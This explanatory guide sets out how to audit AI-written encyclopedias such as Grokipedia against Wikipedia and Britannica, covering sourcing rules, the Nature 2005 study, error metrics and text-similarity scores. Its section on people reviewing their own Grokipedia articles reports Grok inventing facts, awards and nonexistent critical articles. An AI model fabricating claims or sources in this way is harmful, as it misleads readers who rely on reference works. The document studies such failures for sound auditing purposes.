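# How to audit AI-written encyclopedias against human-curated ones

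## What AI-written encyclopedias are and how they differ from Wikipedia and Britannica

An AI-written encyclopedia is a reference work whose articles a language model drafts or rewrites, with little or no human involvement. A language model is a program that learns to produce text by training on a very large amount of it; chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models. The largest AI-written encyclopedia is Grokipedia, which Elon Musk's company xAI (since renamed SpaceXAI) opened to the public on 27 October 2025. Its articles come from Grok, the company's own model. Anyone can read them for free, and several companies' chatbots draw on them to answer questions.

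Musk wanted a replacement for Wikipedia. He had called it woke and an arm of mainstream media propaganda, according to Paoli's *Elon Musk’s ‘Grokipedia’ cites Wikipedia as a source* (2025). He promised a "massive improvement", as quoted in Semafor's *Elon Musk launches ‘anti-woke’ online encyclopedia powered by AI* (2025). The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that hosts Wikipedia, answered that AI companies rely on human-made knowledge and that "even Grokipedia needs Wikipedia to exist".

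The dispute is about accuracy and about who decides what goes into an encyclopedia, a question Britannica and Wikipedia had already answered in opposite ways.

### How Britannica and Wikipedia check their articles

Staff editors at the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, which first appeared in Edinburgh in 1768, commission articles from named experts and check the text before publishing it. Readers trust the result because of the experts' names and the publisher's reputation. Most Britannica articles have no inline citations linking individual sentences to their sources, so a reader who doubts a sentence usually cannot trace where it came from.

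On Wikipedia, volunteers publish first and check afterwards. Almost anyone can change almost any article, and the site keeps every earlier version in a public revision history that shows who changed what and when. Editors discuss disagreements on public talk pages. Since nobody has to prove expertise, Wikipedia's rules emphasize sources instead of authors.

Three of those rules govern content. The first is verifiability, which means that readers must be able to check that a statement comes from a reliable published source. Wikipedia's verifiability policy requires whoever adds material to supply an inline citation for every quotation, for anything another editor has challenged or is likely to challenge, and for contentious statements about people who are alive or recently dead. The source must state the point explicitly. An uncontroversial sentence needs no citation as long as a reliable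 source for it exists, so a count of uncited sentences does not measure how well an article complies.

Verifiability is also different from truth, as an older wording of the policy said explicitly. Editors may not add a fact they know first-hand until a reliable source has published it. By design, Wikipedia will also be wrong where the reliable sources are wrong.

The second rule, no original research, forbids editors from combining several sources into a conclusion that none of them states. The third, neutral point of view, requires articles to present all majority and significant minority views that reliable sources have published, in rough proportion to their prominence. The sources themselves need not be neutral, so the balance of an article depends heavily on which sources count as reliable.

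### The perennial sources list

Wikipedia editors keep a public summary of their past arguments about outlets that come up repeatedly, called the perennial sources list (*Reliable sources/Perennial sources*). The list is an information page, not policy, and consensus on any entry can change. Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025) counted 880 domains on it in *What did Elon change?*, the first full-scale comparison of Grokipedia and Wikipedia. That is a tiny part of the web, so most sources have no rating.

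Wikipedia's main ratings for sources are, from best to worst, "generally reliable", "marginally reliable", "generally unreliable" and "deprecated". Editors may use marginally reliable sources only in certain circumstances, and deprecation amounts to a general prohibition. According to Wikipedia's article on deprecated sources, a good rating does not approve a source in advance for every use, and editors are not obliged to remove a poorly rated source on sight.

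"Blacklisted" is a separate label that is easy to misread. Editors blacklist a site for persistent abuse, usually posting links in bulk. Wikipedia's *Perennial sources list*, an article about the list, gives as examples both Natural News, a site known for anti-vaccine conspiracy theories, and The Points Guy, which covers travel rewards. A count of blacklisted citations therefore mixes spam with falsehood, though some blacklisted sites, such as Infowars, are also deprecated. Ratings can also vary within one outlet. Editors rate the *New York Post* as marginally reliable on entertainment and generally unreliable on everything else, and they rate *Newsweek* lower for the years after 2013. A program that matches citations to the list by domain name alone will miss these differences.

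Musk's supporters object to the list itself because it comes from Wikipedia's editors, whom they accuse of shutting out the right. EDMO, a European network of fact-checkers and researchers, replies in *Elon Musk's latest move* that the editors reject certain right-wing outlets but regularly cite many others, and judge left-wing newspapers by the same principles. This fairly answers the charge of a blanket ban, but it doesn't show that the editors judge individual outlets correctly. An audit that grades Grokipedia by this list is also applying a competitor's standards. Triedman and Mantzarlis use the list only as a rough stand-in for what the Wikipedia community accepts, alongside ratings from outside Wikipedia.

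### Four ways to make an encyclopedia with a language model

AI-written encyclopedias differ from one another at least as much as Britannica differs from Wikipedia. The most important difference is where the model gets its material, because that largely determines which mistakes to expect.

Grokipedia began mainly as a rewrite of Wikipedia. Days after the launch, Musk said his team had told Grok to go through Wikipedia's top million articles and change them. Triedman and Mantzarlis downloaded 883,858 Grokipedia articles between 28 and 30 October 2025. Of these, 496,058 (56%) had a footer stating that the content was adapted from Wikipedia under its Creative Commons licence, which permits reuse with credit. How Grok produced the rest is less clear, since xAI has not published its method. A rewritten article starts with the strengths and errors of the original, and the model adds some of its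 own.

A second approach is to write from retrieved documents. STORM, a research system that a Stanford team presented in 2024, has a model ask questions about a subject, look for answers in web pages and draft an article from what it finds. The team worked with hundreds of articles, while Grokipedia has millions. In principle, a retrieved document should support every statement. The result depends on which documents the search finds and whether the model reports them faithfully.

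In parametric generation, the model writes only from what it learned in training, without consulting documents. Saeed and Razniewski (2026) built LLMpedia this way to find out what a model knows when nobody chooses the questions. The process starts with the American engineer Vannevar Bush. The model proposes six or seven section headings suited to him, writes the article under them and marks the names that deserve links. Each link is a candidate for a further article. Software then merges duplicates such as "Deutschland" and "Germany", drops terms that are too general, such as "engineer", and puts the remaining names in a queue. With OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, this process produced 1,008,947 articles. An automated check could confirm 68.4% of their claims on subjects that Wikipedia covers. The researchers used outside evidence only afterwards, for checking. If the model had been able to look things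 up while it wrote, they could not have separated its memory from the text it had found.

BaiduWiki is an example of the last method, machine translation of another encyclopedia. Baidu, the Chinese search company, launched it on 30 January 2026 in English, French, Spanish, Russian and Japanese. Its roughly one million articles were selected from Baidu Baike, the company's Chinese-language encyclopedia of more than 30 million entries, and translated with AI tools, including Baidu's own model, ERNIE. BaiduWiki is a borderline case of an AI-written encyclopedia because Baidu Baike has millions of human contributors and the models mainly supply the wording. It may contain translation errors, and it also inherits Baidu Baike's choice of subjects and its omissions.

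These categories overlap in practice. Saeed and Razniewski suspect that Grok also works from retrieved text, and they put a question mark beside Grokipedia when they classify systems by method.

Grokipedia also differs from Wikipedia in how its articles are checked. EDMO explains that readers cannot edit them. Registered users can only suggest changes, and Grok, the model that wrote the text, reviews those suggestions. DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*, contrast this with Wikipedia, where a reader who disagrees can see the earlier arguments and step in. They add that Wikipedia, "for better or worse", blocks submissions by AI.

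### Which Grokipedia an audit measured

Grokipedia has changed so much since its launch that a finding about it means little without a date.

| Date | State of Grokipedia | Articles |
|---|---|---|
| 27 October 2025 | Version 0.1 | 885,279 |
| 21 November 2025 | Version 0.2 | over 1 million |
| 14 March 2026 | Apparent rewrite of the whole work, still labelled 0.2 | over 5.6 million |
| 30 September 2026 | Version 0.3 | about 6 million |

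The version numbers don't reliably track changes to the text. DiResta and Robertson inferred the March rewrite from the edit logs, where many suggestions that Grok had once accepted now appeared as rejected because the passages they pointed to no longer existed. xAI didn't give the rewritten text a new number. Version 0.3 mostly changed the design, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *马斯克的AI维基百科Grokipedia推出v0.3版本* (2026), with a new logo and new layouts for the home page and the page of live edits. It followed a halt in editing that began in late April and had since ended. An audit that names only "version 0.2" therefore doesn't show whether its articles date from before or after the March rewrite.

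In *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026) examined articles on 1,394 politicians and found that the average length of Grokipedia's articles fell from around 15,500 words in version 0.1 to 6,500 in version 0.2. This affects any figure expressed per article, because a longer article has more room for errors and citations of bad websites even if its sentences are of the same quality. Figures per claim, per citation or per thousand words are less affected by length. Vlahos and colleagues also state that every earlier study of Grokipedia had used version 0.1, and they warn that some of those findings may be weaker for the later text.

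Some evidence suggests that the early findings last. *Epistemic Substitution* (2025), an audit of the kinds of sources each encyclopedia cites, first compared 1,000 of Wikipedia's most-revised articles with their Grokipedia counterparts. A later revision adds 200 articles from Wikipedia's list of core topics, using Grokipedia texts collected in September 2026. For every category of source, the difference between the two encyclopedias was in the same direction in both samples. But the second sample differs in subject matter as well as date, so it cannot show how much Grokipedia itself had changed.

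### Audits, matched pairs and atomic claims

An audit of an encyclopedia checks a stated sample of its articles against a stated standard, using a procedure that others could repeat. One absurd article found by a journalist doesn't show how common such articles are in Grokipedia, but an audit can estimate that.

Most audits of Grokipedia compare pairs of articles on the same subject, one from each encyclopedia, so differences between the texts can't come from one encyclopedia having picked easier topics. The simplest way to match articles is by identical title, as Triedman and Mantzarlis did, but this can fail for people who share a name. Vlahos and colleagues began with 6,846 politicians and found only 1,836 pairs, since most of the politicians lacked an article in one encyclopedia or the other. They discarded 180 pairs with too little text and 29 with incomplete data on the politician's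 party. They then checked each article for the right birth year and for political words, which eliminated 233 more pairs. When they checked 100 of the remaining pairs by hand, one was still about the wrong person.

An article can contain both true and false statements, so accuracy audits often break it into atomic claims. An atomic claim states a single fact and makes sense on its own. Saeed and Razniewski require that each claim name its subject, assert one thing about it and contain no opinion or hedging. For example, the invented sentence "Ilsa Varga closed the Holmby shipyard in 1994 and put 300 people out of work" contains three atomic claims: Ilsa Varga closed the Holmby shipyard, the Holmby shipyard closed in 1994, and the closure of the Holmby shipyard put 300 people out of work.

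### Five questions about one sentence

People who argue about whether an encyclopedia is "reliable" tend to treat five questions as one: whether a statement is true, whether the citation supports it, whether the source is reliable, whether the encyclopedia covers the subject, and whether the treatment is fair. The sentence about the mayor can pass one of these tests and fail another.

Suppose the town's records confirm all three claims, so the sentence is true. Its citation leads to a report in a respected regional newspaper, which describes the closure and gives the year but has no figure for the jobs. The citation therefore does not support the third claim. If the citation led instead to a blog by Varga's opponent at the last election that gave all three facts, it would support the whole sentence, but the source would be a bad one. An auditor who rates sources by reputation will prefer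 the newspaper, while one who checks the sentence against the source will prefer the blog.

A false statement can also be well sourced. If the shipyard closed in 1995 but the newspaper got the year wrong, the sentence still matches a reliable source, and Wikipedia's rules would let it stand until someone published a correction.

Coverage concerns missing articles. An encyclopedia with no entry on Varga contains no errors about her, and a study of matched pairs cannot detect the gap because it excludes every subject that only one of the two works includes.

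An article can be unfair even if every claim in it is true. Suppose the shipyard had been bankrupt for a year and the whole town council voted with the mayor to close it. Readers of an article that omits these facts will blame Varga, and checking its claims one at a time won't reveal the problem. If omissions like this keep favouring the same side across many articles, the encyclopedia has a slant.

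Auditors also can't apply all five questions to every work. Most Britannica articles have no inline citations to test. LLMpedia's text isn't based on source documents, so auditors can check its sentences only against evidence they find independently. They can apply all five questions to Grokipedia and Wikipedia, which each cite millions of sources.

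## Accuracy judged by experts, from the 2005 Nature comparison onward

The most direct way to check an encyclopedia's accuracy is to ask subject experts. Their existing opinion of the encyclopedia may affect their judgment, so careful studies use blind review, in which experts read articles without knowing the source. The best-known example, published in Nature in 2005, compared Wikipedia with Britannica.

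### The Nature comparison

In December 2005 *Nature* published *Internet encyclopaedias go head to head*, a news article by Jim Giles comparing Wikipedia with Encyclopaedia Britannica. The journal's news staff chose subjects from a wide range of sciences, took the entries from both encyclopedias' websites and sent 50 pairs to experts. Each expert reviewed the two entries on one subject, without being told which encyclopedia each came from, and looked for factual errors, critical omissions and misleading statements. Forty-two experts returned usable reviews, and the news staff counted the problems they reported.

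| | Wikipedia | Britannica |
|---|---|---|
| Errors, omissions and misleading statements | 162 | 123 |
| Average per article | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| Serious errors, such as misinterpreting an important concept | 4 | 4 |

Wikipedia had 32% more errors than Britannica overall, but many readers were more surprised that Britannica had so many. Michael Twidale, an information scientist whom Giles interviewed, said the results were a reminder that "we have an 18-carat standard, not a 24-carat one".

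One pair of articles had a large effect on the totals. Michael Gordin, a historian of science who had written a book on the Russian chemist Dmitri Mendeleev, found 19 errors in Wikipedia's article on Mendeleev and 8 in Britannica's. That difference accounts for 11 of the 39 errors separating the two encyclopedias, and without it Wikipedia would have had 24% more errors than Britannica instead of 32%. With only 42 pairs, a slightly different choice of subjects could have changed the gap noticeably, and four serious errors in each encyclopedia are far too few to show that the two were equally prone to them. The study's results also can't be applied to political subjects, where other researchers have compared the slant of the two encyclopedias.

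### Britannica's objections and Nature's replies

Encyclopædia Britannica responded in March with *Fatally Flawed* (2006), a 20-page open letter that called the study worthless and demanded a full retraction. It also emailed 5,000 customers about the letter, according to *Britannica responds to Nature* (2006), a report in Wikipedia's community newspaper, The Signpost. Nature (2006) refused to retract the article. After Britannica took out newspaper advertisements, the journal published a longer reply that addressed the complaints one by one.

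Several of Britannica's complaints concerned what the experts had read. Its article on lipids (fats and related substances) was 6,000 words long, but the reviewer saw only the 350-word introduction and criticised it for not mentioning saturated fats. Nature replied that it had compared summaries deliberately, because both encyclopedias often have a summary article with links to more detailed ones, and that it had not counted omissions of details that nobody could expect in a summary. It had used excerpts from both works to keep the lengths comparable. This is a fair way to compare introductions, but it cannot show what an encyclopedia as a whole leaves out. Britannica's objection is therefore valid for omissions, but not for false statements in the text the reviewer saw.

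Britannica's strongest objection concerned the article on the aldol reaction, which chemists use to join carbon compounds. Nature's staff had assembled it from passages in two Britannica entries and, according to Britannica, added linking text of their own. They said they had combined entries in a few cases where a search of Britannica's site returned two substantial results, but they accepted that the reviewer may have found the aldol text confusing. Two of the four problems in it were factual errors unrelated to the splicing, so at most two of Britannica's 123 errors came from this mistake by Nature.

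Some of the Britannica text came from outside the main encyclopedia. The pieces on Dolly the sheep, the scientist Stephen Wolfram and Bjørn Lomborg, a critic of the environmental movement, came from old Britannica yearbooks, and Encyclopædia Britannica traced most of the ethanol text to an encyclopedia for younger readers. Nature answered that it had set out to compare the two websites. Someone searching Britannica's site would get these texts too, and Britannica asked readers to cite the yearbook as "Encyclopaedia Britannica Online". That is a good reason to include the entries when testing the website's reliability, but a test of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* proper should leave them out.

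Britannica also argued that dozens of the supposed errors were opinions about what a general encyclopedia should include. The reviewer of an 825-word biography of the physicist Paul Dirac wanted it to cover his work on the monopole, and the reviewer of the article on the Haber process, which makes ammonia, wanted the chemical equation. Nature's staff had tried to allow for this by not counting some omissions that the experts considered critical but ordinary readers would not need. Even so, the objection largely stands, because a total that combines omissions with false statements does not measure how many false statements an encyclopedia contains.

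Nature admitted that it had not checked the experts' claims. One expert wanted Britannica to spell the name of an Italian town "Crotona", and Nature counted this as an error, although "Crotone" is the standard modern spelling. Nature replied that the experts did not know which encyclopedia they were criticising, so their mistakes would have affected both. The review of the Mendeleev entries probably contains a mistake that counted against Wikipedia. Gordin held that Mendeleev was the 13th child in his family. Britannica had called him the 17th, so the "14th child" that Giles lists among the errors was presumably Wikipedia's. Britannica's rebuttal pointed out that scholars disagree about whether he was the 13th or the 14th. If so, Britannica was still wrong to call him the 17th, but Nature may have penalised Wikipedia for a defensible figure.

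Even with blinding, the experts' mistakes can distort the comparison. In its longer reply, Nature wrote that individual mistakes would have averaged out. If the experts wrongly flagged the same number of errors in each encyclopedia, the difference of 39 would be correct, but the percentage difference would be too small. Suppose 40 of the errors in each were false alarms. The true counts would then be 122 for Wikipedia and 83 for Britannica, and Wikipedia would have 47% more errors, not 32%.

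Britannica was wrong to complain that Nature had failed to distinguish minor errors from major ones, since the article gave the number of serious errors in each encyclopedia. The company also objected to the phrase "comes close" because Wikipedia had a third more errors. Nature considered four errors against three close, and readers had the figures to judge for themselves.

A more serious problem is that Nature would not release the experts' full reports. It gave Britannica a list of every error it had counted, but the experts had written their reports only for the journal, and almost all had declined to be named. Nobody outside Nature could therefore repeat the step in which journalists turned the experts' comments into numbers, which Nature said required some judgement.

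Britannica disputed fewer than half of the 123 errors and corrected many of the others. Where its objections hold, they mostly show that Nature overcounted Britannica's errors. Correcting for them would more likely widen Britannica's lead than reverse it.

### Later comparisons with reference works

*The Most Important Laboratory for Social Scientific and Computing Research in History* (2026), an overview of research on Wikipedia, cites larger repeats of the Nature study as evidence that Wikipedia now typically surpasses general encyclopedias such as Britannica. Individual studies disagree more than this suggests, partly because they measured different things.

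A 2008 study in *Reference Services Review* compared nine Wikipedia history entries with Britannica, the *Dictionary of American History* and *American National Biography Online*. According to Wikipedia's external peer review page, the study found that Wikipedia was 80% accurate, against 95–96% for the others, and that at least two of its nine articles had major flaws.

If 20% of Wikipedia's material was wrong and only 4–5% of the others' was, Wikipedia had four to five times as many errors for the same amount of material. Sarah Huggett, in a 2012 article excerpted in infoDOCKET's *New Article* (2012), took these percentages to mean that Wikipedia had only about 15% more errors, but the gap is about 15 percentage points.

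Wikipedia did much better in a blind pilot study four years later. Epic, a British e-learning company, ran the study with Oxford University, and the Wikimedia Foundation reported the results in *Seven years after Nature, pilot study compares Wikipedia favorably to other encyclopedias* (2012). Two or three academics reviewed each of 22 articles in English, Spanish or Arabic. Epic removed details that would give away the source and asked the academics to certify that they had not looked for the originals online. The academics scored each article on accuracy, references, style and overall quality rather than counting errors. English Wikipedia beat Britannica on accuracy and references but not on style. In Arabic, Wikipedia's rivals scored higher on style and equally well on everything else.

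The Wikimedia Foundation had commissioned and paid for this study. Blind marking protects the scores from a sponsor's influence, but not the choice of articles. Epic warned against generalising from such a small sample. The team had struggled to find suitable articles, recruit enough reviewers and disguise the sources, and advised caution about attempting a much larger study. The reviewers liked many of the Wikipedia articles but criticised some for repetition and internal inconsistency.

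Another approach replaces the experts' memory with a written standard. Kräenbring, Monzon Penza and colleagues (2014), in *Accuracy and Completeness of Drug Information in Wikipedia*, picked 100 drugs at random from a list of 300 that medical students in Munich have to learn. They extracted the statements about each drug that two German pharmacology textbooks had in common, and looked for them in German Wikipedia. They reported that Wikipedia was 99.7% accurate and 83.8% complete. A parallel check of 50 drugs in English Wikipedia found similar accuracy and 93.1% completeness.

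The team's written definition of accuracy can't be quite what they calculated. It divides the correct statements in Wikipedia by all the statements in the textbook overlap, so accuracy could never be higher than completeness. They presumably divided by the statements Wikipedia covered.

This design separates errors from omissions, which Nature's total did not. However, the two German textbooks overlapped by only 55% on average, and the researchers did not check anything in Wikipedia outside that overlap. A false sentence about a drug's patent history, for example, would not have lowered the score. The 99.7% applies only to facts standard enough to appear in both textbooks, which are probably the easiest to get right.

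McGill University's *Can you trust Dr. Wikipedia?* describes a 2023 investigation of 100 chemotherapy drugs that rated nearly two-thirds of the Wikipedia articles as poor because they lacked information, such as how to administer the drug and which patients should not take it. An accurate article can still omit something important, but what counts as important depends on the reader. Kräenbring and colleagues asked six pharmacology lecturers about the 224 textbook statements missing from German Wikipedia, and the lecturers considered only 84 of them relevant to a basic course, though a nurse about to give one of the drugs might need the rest.

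### Errors per article and errors per thousand words

Nature's averages are errors per article, 3.86 for Wikipedia (162 errors in 42 articles) and 2.93 for Britannica (123 errors in 42 articles). On the day the study appeared, Jerz (2005) pointed out on a university blog that Wikipedia's articles were longer on average, so Wikipedia might have had fewer errors for the same amount of text. Jerz gave no lengths, but Wikipedia had 1.32 times as many errors, so it had fewer errors per word if the Wikipedia text that the experts read was more than 1.32 times as long as the Britannica text.

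Length matters even more for Grokipedia. Triedman and Mantzarlis found that its articles are much longer than Wikipedia's. Suppose two encyclopedias cover the imaginary Holmby shipyard, and one article is 4.6 times as long as the other.

| | Short article | Long article |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 1,000 | 4,600 |
| Errors | 3 | 6 |
| Errors per thousand words | 3.0 | 1.3 |

The long article has twice as many errors but less than half the error rate. Neither figure is more correct than the other, because they measure different things.

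Someone who reads a whole article about the shipyard will encounter six errors in the long version and three in the short one. Errors per article is the better measure for this reader, and for an editor who has to correct the text. Someone who reads only one paragraph is less likely to encounter an error in the long article than in the short one, so errors per thousand words is the better measure for them. It is also better when a chatbot uses a short passage from an article to answer a question.

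Neither measure helps much if the reader wants a fact that both articles include, such as the year the shipyard closed. Five of the long article's six errors might be in details that the short one leaves out, which would make the long article more reliable on the facts they share. Or all six might be in its opening paragraph. To find out, an auditor has to compare the shared facts directly.

Padding the long article by repeating true facts also lowers its number of errors per thousand words, although the reader learns nothing more. An auditor can avoid this by counting each distinct claim once.

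None of these measures accounts for severity. Wikipedia's article on Mendeleev had 19 errors, and Nature's total counts a mistake about his place among his siblings the same as a wrong account of how his work related to that of the chemist John Dalton. Auditors could give serious errors more weight, but the result depends on the weight they choose. If each serious error counted as ten ordinary ones, Nature's totals would be 198 for Wikipedia and 159 for Britannica, and Wikipedia's excess would shrink from 32% to 25%. It is clearer to report serious errors separately, as Nature did, and to define "serious" before the experts start reading.

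### What people found in their own Grokipedia articles

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a blind expert comparison of Grokipedia with Wikipedia or Britannica, although experts have blind-tested WikiCrow, a system that writes articles about human genes. In *Wikipedia vs Grokipedia*, a self-published comparison of seven topics such as blockchain and space technology, Orban gave both encyclopedias 5 out of 5 for accuracy and took this as proof that AI can match human editors. Nature's experts found three or four problems in an average entry, so Orban's scoring was probably too coarse to pick up errors.

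A blind test of Grokipedia would be difficult because experts might recognise a language model's style, and because many articles share so much text with Wikipedia that both versions would contain the same errors. So far, the main evidence from experts comes from those who have read Grokipedia's articles about themselves.

Larry Sanger, who co-founded Wikipedia and is now one of its critics, reviewed Grokipedia's article about him within two days of the site's launch. In *Grokipedia*, Sanger (2025) gave the article a C. Most of its errors were minor, such as misplaced emphasis or inferences that would sound plausible to a stranger. More seriously, the article described his family as only nominally religious, which Grok had made up, and implied that he had opposed open editing, although he had brought that model to Wikipedia. He traced several inaccuracies to bad sources. The article was slightly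 longer than Wikipedia's, at 5,901 words against 5,592, but would have been shorter if it hadn't repeated itself, including by summarizing his dissertation three times. Sanger did think that Grokipedia's wider range of sources gave it richer and more relevant detail.

In *Grokipedia's Politicized Hallucinations (About Me)*, the *New York Times* reporter Charlie Savage found that Grokipedia's article about him gave the basic facts of his life correctly and in more detail than Wikipedia, but that its sections on political controversies referred to articles that had never existed. According to Grokipedia, a writer at the conservative magazine *National Review* had criticised Savage's coverage of a court case. In fact, Savage had criticised the magazine's coverage, and the writer had admitted an error and corrected it. Savage concluded that Grokipedia might be useful on subjects without a political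 side, but that Grok invents things when it looks for conservative criticism and can't find enough.

EDMO reports that the *Guardian* asked Richard Evans, a historian of the Third Reich, to test Grokipedia. He found several false statements in its article about him.

Bill Adair, who founded the fact-checking site PolitiFact and teaches journalism at Duke University, made the most detailed count. *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes* (Adair, 2026), published a month after version 0.3 came out, describes two Grokipedia articles about him. One had merged him with a baseball player and coach of the same name who died in 2002, and it had too many errors to count. The other was about him alone and had 32 errors in 5,600 words. Seven were details that Grok had apparently made up, such as an award from Manhattan College. Wikipedia's article about him was 700 words long and had no errors.

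Length does not explain this difference. Adair's count works out to 5.7 errors per thousand words for Grokipedia, and at that rate a 700-word article would contain four. Grokipedia's article also explained PolitiFact's rating scale eight times, so its error rate per distinct claim was probably even higher.

Adair also criticized Wikipedia's article for dwelling on trivial events in his career, giving too little weight to bigger ones and containing no criticism of his work. A count of errors would miss these faults. It would also miss the strengths he saw in Grok, which he thought was good at finding details in obscure parts of the internet and sometimes added context and balance that Wikipedia's editors could learn from.

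People are very good at spotting false statements about themselves. Savage knew at once that he had never written one of the articles Grokipedia attributed to him, while an outside expert might have spent an hour looking for it. The four also had different sympathies, so hostility to Musk is a poor explanation for what they reported. Sanger welcomed Grokipedia as competition for Wikipedia and still found serious errors.

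Their reports can't be used to estimate an error rate, because nobody chose the articles at random. People whose articles are accurate have little reason to write about them. If only one Grokipedia biography in a hundred had serious errors, plenty of people would still have a complaint to publish, because the encyclopedia has millions of articles. Those complaints might look just like the ones about an encyclopedia in which every biography was wrong. Journalists and historians with long public records are also not typical subjects, and the accuracy of articles on rivers or enzymes can't be estimated from their biographies. Sanger thought his article was fairly representative of the others he had browsed, but he could not check those against his own life.

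The four also had no common definition of an error. Sanger's complaints included misplaced emphasis. Adair counted the errors in both encyclopedias himself, knowing which was which. Sanger also objected to the false claim about his opposition to open editing. He says some journalists had already printed it, so it might have passed Wikipedia's verifiability rule.

To turn checks like these into a proper measurement, researchers would have to choose people at random from those with biographies in both encyclopedias, ask them to mark errors in both versions using the same written definition of an error, and report how many did not reply.

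## Coverage and copying: which subjects appear and how much text is new

Any figure for Grokipedia's accuracy depends on how much of its text comes from Wikipedia. A copied article contains the same errors as the original, so checking it measures the work of Wikipedia's editors, not Grok's. In *Musk's AI-powered Grokipedia*, written for PolitiFact, Tuquero (2025) found that articles were often lifted almost entirely from Wikipedia and that the problems arose where the two differed.

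An error rate averaged over copied and new text understates the accuracy gap between Grok's own writing and Wikipedia. Suppose 2 of every 100 claims in Wikipedia are wrong, 8 of every 100 that Grok writes itself are wrong, and half of Grokipedia's claims are copied from Wikipedia. A random sample of Grokipedia's claims would then contain an average of 5 errors per 100, only 3 more than Wikipedia, although Grok's own writing has 6 more. If 90% of the claims were copied, the average would fall to 2.6, only 0.6 more than Wikipedia, even though Grok's own writing was no more accurate. An auditor can recover the real gap by dividing the overall gap by the share of claims that are new (3 ÷ 0.5 = 6, or 0.6 ÷ 0.1 = 6). This assumes that Wikipedia is equally accurate on the articles Grok copied and the ones it rewrote. Comparing the rewritten articles directly with their Wikipedia counterparts avoids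 that assumption.

In *Selective divergence between Grokipedia and Wikipedia articles*, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026) matched 17,790 of Wikipedia's 20,000 most-edited articles with the Grokipedia versions they downloaded in November 2025. They separated similar pairs from dissimilar ones and estimated reading difficulty as the years of US schooling a reader would need.

| Pairs | Mean words, Wikipedia | Mean words, Grokipedia | School grade, Wikipedia | School grade, Grokipedia |
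|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 17,790 | 6,280 | 7,662 | 10.7 | 14.5 |
| 6,089 close pairs (34%) | 5,062 | 5,125 | 10.2 | 10.0 |
| 11,701 divergent pairs (66%) | 6,915 | 8,983 | 10.9 | 16.9 |

Grokipedia's articles take almost four more years of schooling to read than Wikipedia's on average, but that average combines two very different groups. The near-copies are as easy to read as the originals, while the rewritten articles require six more years.

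Even the near-copies had fewer references per 1,000 words than the Wikipedia originals (21 compared with 34). A near-copy can therefore be as accurate as the original but harder to check.

### How similarity scores work

A similarity score is a number for how close two texts are in wording or in meaning. Word-weight cosine, usually called TF-IDF cosine, compares wording. A program counts how often each word occurs in an article and multiplies the count by a weight. The weight is large for words that few articles contain, such as "shipyard", and close to zero for words that nearly all of them contain, such as "the". This turns each article into a list of numbers, one per word. For two articles with the numbers a₁, a₂, … and b₁, b₂, … for the same words, the score is

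cosine = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) / (√(a₁² + a₂² + …) × √(b₁² + b₂² + …))

It is 1 if the articles use the same words in the same proportions, and 0 if they have no weighted words in common.

Suppose a short text about the Holmby shipyard has the numbers 3 for "shipyard", 2 for "mayor" and 1 for "saved". A second text is identical except that "ruined" replaces "saved". The top of the fraction is 9 + 4 = 13, the bottom is 14, and the score is 0.93. The texts therefore look nearly identical, even though the changed word reverses the judgement of the mayor. In a full-length article, the same change would hardly affect the score.

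Word-weight cosine also ignores word order, so "the mayor sued the council" and "the council sued the mayor" get the maximum similarity score of 1. To find copied phrases, researchers count the sequences of two or three consecutive words that the articles share.

Embedding cosine is meant to compare meaning. A language model assigns each passage a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine formula is the same as before. Triedman and Mantzarlis split every article into chunks of 250 tokens (words or parts of words), with consecutive chunks overlapping by 100 tokens to avoid cutting passages awkwardly. They used Google's EmbeddingGemma model to convert the chunks into embeddings. Then they compared each Wikipedia chunk with every chunk of the matching Grokipedia article and averaged the highest score for each Wikipedia chunk.

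If the matching starts from Wikipedia's chunks, as this description suggests, text that Grok added doesn't lower the score. A Grokipedia article could contain the whole Wikipedia article plus 5,000 new words and still score 1. The score would then measure how much of Wikipedia's material Grokipedia keeps, not how much of Grokipedia is new.

Embedding scores are also high for text that wasn't copied. Saeed and Razniewski compared Grokipedia and LLMpedia with Wikipedia on 1,000 heavily edited subjects. LLMpedia's model had no access to Wikipedia while writing, but its articles had an embedding cosine of 0.773, against 0.811 for Grokipedia. Most of that similarity must come from the shared subject and whatever the model learned from Wikipedia in training. Word-weight cosine separated the two much better, at 0.256 for LLMpedia and 0.493 for Grokipedia.

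Scores from different studies aren't comparable. *Directional Semantic Drift Across Grokipedia Versions* (Batzdorfer and Tölkes, 2026) reported a mean embedding cosine of 0.943 for articles about cities. It used a different embedding model and averaged all the sentences of an article into one list of numbers, which tends to blur differences. The score therefore doesn't show that Grokipedia copies more text in articles about cities than in articles about other subjects.

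Similarity scores don't measure accuracy. In *How Similar Are Grokipedia and Wikipedia?*, an earlier and longer version of the study of 17,790 pairs, Yasseri and Mohammadi (2025) warn that invented claims, selective omissions and subtle shifts in rhetoric are outside its scope. Triedman and Mantzarlis say their method can miss single words that change how an event is interpreted. A low score doesn't by itself indicate a fault. Grokipedia's article on the Canadian actress Ellen David differs from Wikipedia's partly because Grok turned a long list of films into a readable summary and a table.

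### How much of Grokipedia is copied

The simplest way to measure copying is to count the articles with a footer marking them as adapted from Wikipedia. In October 2025, 56% of Grokipedia's articles had this footer. Triedman and Mantzarlis found that those articles had a mean similarity of 0.90 to their Wikipedia counterparts, compared with 0.77 for the rest.

The footer is an imperfect guide to copying. Grokipedia's article on the Mejia Thermal Power Station in India had no footer, but it contained passages identical to Wikipedia's, including the mistake "Commissioned on 1996". Articles with the footer came with a public log of Grok's changes to the Wikipedia text, so many were edited rather than exact copies. The 56% is therefore the share of articles that xAI labelled as adapted, and the share containing copied text was higher.

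Mohammadi and Yasseri compared the texts themselves, calculating eight similarity measures for each pair and combining them into a single score that captured 94% of the variation. The scores formed two clusters, one of close pairs and one of divergent pairs, with relatively few in between. The overlap in three-word sequences, reported in the earlier version, shows the same pattern, averaging 0.373 but ranging from 0.005 to 1.

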